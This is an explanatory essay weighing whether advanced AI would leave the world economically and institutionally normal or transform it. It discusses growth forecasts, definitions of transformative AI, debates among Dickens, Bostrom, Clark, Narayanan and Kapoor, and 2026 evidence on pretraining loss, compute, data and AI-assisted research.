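# Would advanced AI leave the world normal or transform it?

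## What counts as a normal future and what counts as a transformed one

Economists, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether advanced AI would leave the world much as it is or change it as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Most planning already assumes an answer. A baseline is the future a forecaster assumes when there is no particular reason to expect another. In the usual baseline, called business as usual, output per person keeps rising by roughly two percent a year and institutions change only gradually. A student who begins ten years of medical training relies on this baseline, as does a bank that writes a thirty-year mortgage.

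Pension forecasters have to state what they assume about the future economy. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects the finances of the US public pension system to 2100. In its central case, output per hour worked eventually grows by 1.63 percent a year, unemployment stays at 4.5 percent, and the pay of workers and the self-employed settles at about 61 percent of national output. Productivity grows by 1.93 percent a year in the more favourable case and 1.33 percent in the less favourable one, a narrow range for three quarters of a century.

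The agency's actuaries explain in *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) that they extend long historical trends because nobody can foresee innovation well, then adjust for known differences, such as slower gains in schooling. They write that AI might help lift productivity growth from its recent slow pace back to the long-run average, which makes AI part of their normal future. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the productivity assumption unpersuasive, but she worries that it is too optimistic.

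### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, based on budget figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026), which makes forecasts for Congress. Adjusted for inflation, GDP growth is roughly the sum of growth in output per hour, the number of workers and the hours each one works. From 1969 to 2019, output per hour grew by 1.60 percent a year and the number of workers by 1.35 percent, while hours per worker fell by 0.20 percent, and GDP grew by 2.8 percent a year. The American workforce now grows much more slowly, and CBO expects potential GDP to grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

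Anything that grows at a constant rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 70 divided by the percentage. Modest differences in the rate turn into large differences in the outcome:

| Growth a year | Time to double | Size after 50 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.05 |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.6 |
| 2% | 35 years | 2.7 |
| 4% | 18 years | 7.1 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | about 9,100 |

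According to 80,000 Hours, in *This could be the most important century*, the world economy grew more slowly than the rate in the top row for nearly all of human history, but has grown by more than two percent a year since about 1800. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *The "most important century" blog post series* that even this rate cannot last indefinitely.

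Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, describe it as the residual. In the standard accounting,

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth,

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 2.3 percent, capital by 2.5 percent and hours worked by 0.3 percent, and α is 0.4. TFP growth is then 2.3 − 1.0 − 0.18, or about 1.1 percent.

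*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that CBO projects the same 1.1 percent for American business outside farming over the next thirty years, and that it attributes 0.1 percentage point a year to AI over the coming decade. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would assume a larger contribution from AI but doubts that anybody can know the real number, Columbia Gorge News reported. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half percentage point of TFP growth would lower federal debt after three decades by 39 percent of GDP, from a baseline of 175 percent, if Congress changed nothing in response. Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) found that GDP growth affects budget projections more than any other variable.

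All these American figures describe frontier growth, the growth of the richest economies, which cannot grow by copying richer ones. China's economy grew nearly ten percent a year for three decades while it adopted techniques invented elsewhere. Frontier growth has typically been about two percent a year per person for some 150 years. Explosive growth is about ten times as fast as that, as in the bottom row of the table.

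### Three meanings of "normal"

People who predict a normal future can mean different things. Some mean that the pace of change stays familiar, with economic growth near two percent a year. Others mean that daily life stays familiar, with most adults still working for pay, training for careers and retiring from them. Still others mean that people stay in control of their institutions, so that voters, judges, managers and owners still make the important decisions and can reverse them.

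The world can easily stay normal in one of these senses while changing in another. In the second quarter of 2020, American GDP was more than nine percent below its peak of a few months before, and the pandemic had upended daily life. Yet legislatures and courts kept working, and by early 2021 output had passed its old peak. In another country, AI systems could draft every budget, court ruling and business plan, and the officials who sign them might no longer understand them well enough to object. Growth there might still be two percent, and the high street might look the same for years. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", they mean that it will spread gradually and stay under human control, which still allows a good deal of change in how people work. Anyone who argues against a normal future has to specify which kind they think is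 impossible.

### Defining advanced AI and transformation

The best-known definition is in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more concrete test that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the necessary work of the scientists behind another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. AI-based surveillance or weapons would also count if they drove the transition themselves. The test does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches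 people at everything.

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars, or the later upheavals that business writers call the second and third industrial revolutions. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller than Karnofsky had in mind.

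*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines a change as transformative when it is practically irreversible, and grades such changes by how broad and how extreme they are. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but left most of life unchanged, while electricity affected almost every part of life. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions also changed the long-run trends in measures of human well-being, and the paper reserves the label "radically transformative" for AI that could do the same.

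A simpler test is whether economic growth becomes explosive. Anyone can check this afterwards, but the test covers only what GDP captures. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, point to work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what GDP misses, including free digital goods and better personalised services, where AI might do much of its good. Growth is also only one of nine "Grand Challenges" that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set for their field in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. The others include the distribution of income, decision-making power and human well-being.

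Other definitions, such as Karnofsky's wage test, are based on what the machines can do. Agrawal and colleagues asked the contributors to their volume to assume something stronger, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." It would consist of millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

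Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the work people now do, at least the cognitive part, as well as they can and at lower cost. This definition covers AI's abilities and not its effects, because if AI had to transform society to count as advanced, it would transform society by definition and there would be no question to answer. A transformation means a change in how people live, work and govern themselves at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

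### Three hard cases

Between 1870 and 1970, output per person in the United States grew by about two percent a year, enough to multiply income roughly sevenfold in a century. In 1870 about half of American workers farmed, and the ordinary home had no electricity, telephone or running water. By 1974 farming took under four percent of all hours worked, according to Social Security Administration figures, and households took cars, refrigerators and antibiotics for granted. The growth-rate definition does not count this period as transformative, even though work and home life changed greatly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call electricity and the combustion engine transformative, which is one level below radical in their classification.

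Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, however, use "industrial revolution" for the whole break with the past that began with steam and coal, including the growth that followed. By that definition, the American century is part of the benchmark for transformation. Britain's growth per person in the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution was also slower than two percent. So steady growth at the usual rate doesn't guarantee that life will stay familiar, at least over a hundred years. It did give people time to adjust, because a farmer's children and grandchildren could move into factories and offices over several decades.

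If the world economy grew by four percent a year but there was little paid work, the growth rate would be unremarkable, since the American economy grew that fast in the 1960s. But AI would long since have passed Karnofsky's wage test, and the trustees' pension forecast would be badly wrong, because payroll taxes rise and fall with earnings. If earnings fell from 61 to 10 percent of GDP and the tax rate stayed constant, payroll tax revenue would fall by about five sixths relative to GDP. It would then take 46 years of four percent growth to bring revenue back to its original amount.

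If wages no longer supported most households, that would seem to be as big a change as the shift of workers out of farming, whatever happened to GDP. Some economists take this possibility seriously. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Dynan and colleagues work through a much milder scenario, in which total factor productivity growth is one percentage point faster, there are six percent fewer workers, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the distribution.

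The opposite mixture is a world in which output grows by 20 percent a year while elections and courts work as before. The economy would double within one presidential term. People would still be in charge, but old rules would have strange results. A new US Social Security pension reflects wages at the time of retirement and afterwards rises only with prices, as Dynan and colleagues explain. If real wages grow by 1.14 percent a year, as the program's trustees expect in the long run, a pension loses about a fifth of its value relative to wages over twenty years. If they grew by 20 percent a year, it would lose more than 97 percent. Judges could apply the statute faithfully and still produce a result that legislators never intended. Such a world would be transformed in pace and probably in daily life, but its voters could at least amend the statute.

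### The two camps

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort the participants in this debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and skeptics, who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fits S-shaped curves to many kinds of trends, also make long-range predictions but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden distrust long-range prediction altogether.

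On this account, the camps disagree about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold back further progress. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, growth stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady, and if innovations outpace bottlenecks, there is runaway growth. Fisher and Severini think that science cannot settle any of these questions, and that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument.

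That seems too pessimistic about evidence. A machine that does a job more cheaply affects wages in the same way whether or not it understands anything, so whether it is truly intelligent may matter little here. Forecasts about growth can also be checked eventually. Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 percent, and in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. The skeptics have stronger support in work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. If that decline reversed as AI took over research, it would establish a good part of the transformationalists' case. Their case would be much weaker if the decline continued even though AI could do most of the research.

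Productivity growth can also help tell the two futures apart. American output per hour has grown by an average of 1.06 to 2.64 percent a year in the business cycles since 1969, so a few good years would be weak evidence of a transformation, but an average above three percent over a whole cycle would be the highest since then. Labour's share of GDP, which the trustees estimate at 58 percent for 2025 and expect to recover, would show whether paid work was becoming less central to the economy. No comparable statistic exists for human control, so judging it would require finding out who can overrule an AI system's decisions and how often they do.

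## The argument that AI progress either stalls or transforms society

Some people who write about AI consider a normal future with advanced AI in it incoherent, and not just unlikely. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI capability either keeps growing or stops growing.
2. If it keeps growing, AI comes to do nearly all human work, including research and work that takes judgement.
3. People and organisations use such AI widely.
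4. Its use greatly speeds up economic and technical change.
5. Institutions built around human labour, such as payroll taxes and professional licences, do not survive this unchanged.

It follows that no future contains both advanced AI and a normal world.

Someone who expects AI progress to end next year could accept every premise, because the argument doesn't depend on AI continuing to improve. Premises 3 to 5 are enough for the conclusion as stated, because they start from AI that can already do most work. Premises 1 and 2 support the further claim that AI progress must either stall or transform society. Without them, AI might keep improving for centuries but never become able to do most human work.

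Premise 5 is too weak as worded, because institutions changed a good deal in the twentieth century and the argument requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Premise 4 may be stronger than necessary, since the loss of most paid work would transform society even at an ordinary rate of economic growth.

### Dickens and the future of meat

Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* that only two futures are plausible. He was addressing animal advocates on 29 March, during a debate on AGI and animals held by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. In one future, AI progress slows down, either because it reaches a natural limit or because civilisation decides to stop until it knows how to make AI safe. In the other, superintelligent AI, which outperforms people at practically everything, brings digital minds, self-replicating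 space probes and structures that capture the energy of whole stars.

Dickens supports the claim about speed by calculating that researchers who think 100 times as fast as people would do 500 years of work in about five. Dickens also borrows an illustration from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Someone who experienced England from 1520 to 2020 as if it were five years would notice almost no change in daily life during the first year. In the fourth, railways, the telegraph, electric light and aeroplanes would all arrive within months of each other.

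Dickens admits that the five-year figure is a rough guess. Some research cannot be done in parallel, but AI might be smarter than people as well as faster. A commenter called titotal objected that Dickens assumes every technology anyone has proposed will arrive. Someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in every pocket and no astronaut beyond the moon. The objection weakens his list of technologies more than his expectation of great change.

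The forecasts that Dickens attacks concern cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising or slaughtering animals. One of them, *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a post from the same month, argues that AGI could probably finish the science but that the rest is much less certain. Supplying even 0.3 percent of the world's projected meat production in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's present bioreactor capacity. Regulators might still insist on slow human review. Seven US states have outlawed the product, mainly under pressure from the farm lobby, and the post identifies no obvious way for AGI to reverse that.

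Dickens objects that such forecasts treat AGI inconsistently. They assume it can do the work of the best scientists but is only an office tool in politics, where lobbyists, legislators and inspectors carry on as in 2026. A system that can design a growth medium for muscle cells can also draft a statute, run a campaign or staff the agency that reviews the product, because AGI is general by definition. Dickens thinks it reasonable to decline to predict what governments will look like after AGI, since nobody knows, but points out that assuming they will stay the same is also a prediction.

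The cultivated meat post gives illustrative odds of 95 percent that AGI solves the science, 85 percent that manufacturing scales up, 50 percent that regulators speed up, 40 percent that political opposition eases and 70 percent that consumers accept the product. Multiplied together, these give about an 11 percent chance that all five happen. The two technical steps alone come to 81 percent, so the low total is almost entirely due to the three social ones. If each of those were 90 percent, the total would be 59 percent, and if each were 10 percent, it would be below 0.1 percent. Dickens thinks present-day politics gives nobody a basis for choosing between such figures.

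Mixed forecasts also shape advice about money. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) estimates a better than 20 percent chance that transformative AI (TAI) will provide a technical roadmap to cultivated meat within 15 years. It argues that campaigns against factory farming might then become 2 to 10 times as cost-effective, so advocates should invest their funds now and spend them later. The plan works only if, after transformative AI, investors still own their shares and there are still people for campaigners to persuade.

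### When a mixed forecast is defensible

These forecasts do not strictly contradict themselves, but they need a reason why a general ability would not help overcome regulatory obstacles. Some of their defenders offer one. In the comments, the cultivated meat post's author suggested that society might require humans to make final decisions for longer than one would expect. The post also has a better answer to Dickens, which is that the conventional meat industry would have AGI too, and more money to spend on it. If both sides of a political fight gain equally capable campaigners, the fight could end in the same deadlock as before.

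Tastes may be harder to change than laws. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that advanced AI would make all food so cheap that price would hardly matter. A millionaire who could eat conventional meat for a year for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 would choose the one they liked better, and many people like their food to seem natural. The paper therefore estimates an 80 percent chance that somebody develops cultivated meat and, if so, a 40 percent chance that it becomes the majority of meat production, or 32 percent overall.

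Several commenters who work on AI safety questioned the estimate's assumption that humans as we know them will continue to exist. One pointed out that a company with mines on Venus would send robots, which do not eat meat, instead of making the planet habitable for human miners. Even if the estimate is right, a world where goods are nearly free would hardly count as normal just because people still eat farmed beef.

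A forecaster can also leave AGI out. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) explicitly assumes that neither AGI nor transformative AI will arrive in the next five years, and considers how far AI might ease obstacles to cultivated meat such as regulatory approval and political bans. This approach is consistent, but the forecast no longer applies if the assumption is wrong.

James Özden, replying to Dickens, defended planning for a familiar world. He argued that advocates can probably do little today about a very strange future, so most of their influence lies in scenarios where change is slower. This is a sound reason to work on present-day laws, provided the same plan does not also depend on AGI making cultivated meat cheap.

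### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The idea predates today's AI systems. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Like Dickens, Bostrom allows for an exception, since research might end.

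The conjecture is not true by definition, since it would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that no amount of effort ever produced it, or if nobody ever developed one even though research in general continued. It rests on the idea that broad progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology easy to develop. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so the argument about AI also needs premise 3, on wide use.

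Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run futures into four families:

- extinction
- recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and rebuilds itself again and again
- a plateau, in which technology levels off near or somewhat above its present level
- posthumanity, a radical change in the human condition, with or without changes to human biology

The plateau comes closest to a normal future, but Bostrom thinks it is unlikely. If technology stopped advancing now, we would have reached the final human condition in the middle of exceptionally rapid change. If it levelled off later, something would have to stop it, and Bostrom finds nothing in physics that would. Technical difficulty could stop progress only if it blocked every route, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and people could not break the problem into manageable steps.

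Humanity might also choose to stop progress, but every country would have to keep to that choice for tens of thousands of years. Surveillance or mind control strong enough to enforce it might itself transform the human condition. Bostrom grants that a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system might use surveillance to preserve the status quo.

These timescales limit how much the conjecture supports the argument about AI. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it is near, and he allows 10,000 years for it to arrive. An eighty-year pause would be consistent with the conjecture, yet it would outlast the American pension forecast to 2100. The four families also show that AI progress could stall without leaving the world normal, since a collapse of civilisation would end AI research just as a technical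 barrier would.

### Clark's challenge

In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture given at Oxford on 20 May, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, poses the argument as a challenge: "Tell me how the world stays normal". Clark openly assumes that progress will continue, on the grounds that AI performance grows fairly predictably with computing power and data, and that companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities. Clark predicts a Nobel-winning discovery by a team of people and AI in April 2027, and AI that can design its own successors unaided by December 2028. Clark's most cautious forecast is that large parts of the economy will change profoundly in the coming years.

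Much of Clark's evidence comes from his own work. Compiling graphs from research papers used to take him weeks and now takes AI minutes. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which has about 4,000 people but feels to him like a company of 40,000. This is good evidence that a software company can hand over much of its work to AI, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or building sites. Clark also has an obvious stake in AI's success.

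Clark expects AI to push human labour into other parts of the economy, while Dickens expects close to 100 percent unemployment even if AI gets no further than the 99th percentile of human ability. Clark also does not treat continued progress as inevitable, since he thinks a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good.

### Is it a false choice?

A commenter called Hodz told Dickens that only two futures exist in a technical sense, because "slows down" covers far too many outcomes. The objection is a serious one. If every modest outcome counts as a stall, the argument amounts to the claim that AI will transform society unless it does not. To avoid this, one has to define a stall by what AI systems can do and not by what happens to society. A stall is then an end or long pause in the growth of AI capability, and four combinations are possible:

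| | The world stays normal | The world is transformed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI capability keeps growing** | The argument excludes this | Radical change through AI |
| **AI capability stalls** | Business as usual | AI stalls late, when it can already do most work |

Narayanan and Kapoor defend something close to the excluded combination. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that they do not expect capabilities to stall. They expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, because AI brings benefits and harms only once people deploy it, and deployment requires new products, habits and laws. They therefore dispute premise 3, at least on any short timetable. They too warn that combining parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

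Narayanan and Kapoor's normal future includes a great deal of change. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint article with three *AI 2027* authors, who expect radical change within a decade. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* replies that automation on this scale would be highly abnormal. That seems right about work, even if growth stays ordinary and people stay in charge.

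AI that stopped near human level could still transform society. Companies could run many cheap copies of an expert, so Dickens expects almost everyone to lose their jobs. That would depend on what the systems cost and how far robots advance, and governments or unions could protect some jobs through rules. Still, a world with unlimited cheap expertise seems unlikely to stay normal for long. The level at which AI progress stops therefore matters more than whether it stops, and a more careful version of the argument would be that AI either stalls before it can do most human work or transforms society.

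The more promising middle case is AI that is superhuman in some fields and weak in others. Hodz imagined systems that replace all programmers and assist mathematicians everywhere but cannot do investigative reporting, laboratory work or personal care. Dickens replied on 1 April that this is virtually impossible, because AI with such skill in programming and mathematics would speed up AI development and soon help overcome its own weaknesses.

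That answer assumes that a shortage of programming and mathematics holds AI research back. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took two decades, it argues, because present AI learns inefficiently, and it sees no reason why AI should never learn as efficiently as people, or more so. The teenagers' example shows that fast learning is possible, but not that current methods will achieve it.

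AI could therefore go on matching people in some abilities but not others, though anyone who predicts this should be able to say which abilities will stay missing and why. Even then, the world might not be normal, because AI that could take over jobs that pay more than half of the world's wages would pass Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, even if people still did much of the work.

In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects to treating a stall and a transformation as the only two options. Cowen is willing to accept that AI will become very powerful, but regards this as "a continuum rather than a discrete point". If so, nobody will be able to name the day the normal world ended. The two ends of the continuum would still differ, however. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about intelligence, noting that people may argue over whether Mozart was smarter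 than Einstein, but not over whether Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew.

### Does the argument need a date?

The argument is of little use for planning unless it includes a date. AI might improve slowly for two centuries, without ever stalling, before it transformed society. Everyone who took out a thirty-year mortgage in 2026 would then have repaid it in a normal world.

Dickens conceded much of this in the comments on 30 March. He agreed that AGI is not guaranteed to arrive soon and that planning for worlds without it has value. If timelines are long, he wrote, advocates should focus on traditional work such as vegan campaigns and welfare reforms. He still rejected forecasts in which AI revolutionises technology but leaves everything else unchanged. His concession makes slow progress a third possibility for the next few decades, so the claim that only two futures are plausible holds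 at most for the long run or after AGI arrives.

A planner also needs to know how long society takes to change once AI can do most work. Suppose AI reaches this level in 2036 and institutions take 15 years to adapt. Until 2051, regulators and courts might work much as before alongside machines that could replace them, and a mixed forecast would be correct for those years. Dickens expects no such interval, because he thinks superintelligence will follow soon after AGI. The cultivated meat post acknowledges that most of its conclusions would fail in that case. The AI Futures Project adds that progress can be continuous and still very fast.

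### Which premise carries the most weight

The argument depends most on premise 2, that continued progress leads to AI that can do nearly all human work. The two camps in the joint article by Kapoor and colleagues have very different pictures of the long-term future, but they agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether AI will reach strong AGI, and how soon.

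Premise 3, on wide use, partly depends on premise 2, because a system that could learn any job as well as a person would be easier to adopt than one that needed new procedures for every task. Premises 4 and 5 are most open to doubt if the change takes several decades. The tasks that still needed people could then hold growth near its usual rate, and legislators would have time to rewrite tax and pension rules before the old ones failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might remain useful on such a gradual route to strong AGI, but they consider the endpoint too distant to foresee or plan for.

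## Whether AI progress could stall by itself

The second premise fails if AI capability stops growing before AI can do most human work. Governments might stop progress on purpose, but it could also stall because companies run short of chips, data or money, or because present methods can only improve so far. Physics doesn't seem to limit AI to today's level, since a human brain does that work on about 20 watts.

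### Where capability stands in December 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter.

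Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose even more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

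Single tests can mislead because companies can train their models to do well on them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it rose by about 3 points between April and August 2025, and by more than 8 in the following seven months, to 158.6. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the size of the speed-up is also uncertain.

### The acceleration in pretraining

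Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and code, by having it predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly it predicts material that it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed this number for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The last column below converts it into the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

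| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The first OpenAI model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the numbers OpenAI had released for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

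The fast period covers only nine months at one company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in 2024 and may not have corrected for this. That could have made earlier progress look slower than it was, but it would not explain the drop in 2026.

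The cause of the acceleration matters more for predicting a stall. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the company was catching up, and its progress should soon slow.

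Even that explanation fits poorly with the prediction of a stall. According to Mowshowitz, the numbers differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stopped improving, but the company made its models far more capable by training them to reason through problems before answering. This training doesn't lower log-perplexity.

A flat loss curve would be weak evidence that capability had stalled. Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict every line of code a programmer will write. Pachocki does not know how low it can go, but he expects that near that limit, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

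### Chips, electricity and data

Pretraining needs ever more computing power because of diminishing returns. Under the standard scaling laws, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power law in computing power. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would cut that part by 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent would take another tenfold increase.

Epoch AI's best-known estimate of how long AI training can keep scaling up is now two years old. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues judged that by 2030 a company could probably run a training job about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. They expected electricity to be the tightest limit, because a single site might draw one to five gigawatts, the output of one to five large nuclear reactors. The next tightest was chip supply, which depends on how quickly manufacturers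 can expand advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory production.

The computing power used in training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the limit of 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute around the end of 2029, between six and seven years after its release in March 2023. After that, training could grow only as fast as new power stations and chip factories were built. This suggests that growth in computing power would slow around 2030, but would not have to stop.

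Data could run short sooner. Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. How much this matters depends on how much past progress came from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public datasets and model designs representing the years 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, nearly doubling every year.

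Patel and Han point out that if synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, adds little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of data. They have no particular reason to expect this, and they did not test synthetic data. Their models were also tiny by current standards. Large models may benefit less from careful data selection, and better designs may have helped mainly by making large training runs possible.

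### Researchers

Human researchers take years to train, but AI has begun to do part of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. AI "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5.

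The 26 percent is a share of work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. METR, which had unusually deep access to the company, tried to find out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main findings, as Cotra summarises them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), are that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. Outsiders cannot check the second finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

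Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, calculates how much AI must speed up researchers' work for the overall rate of progress to double. Capability depends on the computing power used in training, which grows at rate *c*, and on efficiency, which researchers improve at rate *s*. Total progress is *c* + *s*, so for it to double while *c* stays the same, efficiency must improve 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast as before. If *c* is between half of *s* and equal to *s*, that is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's central range.

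But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times. Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help, and Cotra guesses that the figure is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

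If this is right, a shortage of human researchers is unlikely to stop progress soon, though a shortage of computing power for experiments might. Cotra warns that if each gain in capability speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, long before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-off benefit later. The frontier as a whole has not sped up twice, as it might have if automation had added a second acceleration. Still, if progress doubled in speed once and then continued steadily at the higher speed, it would not have stalled.

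### Money

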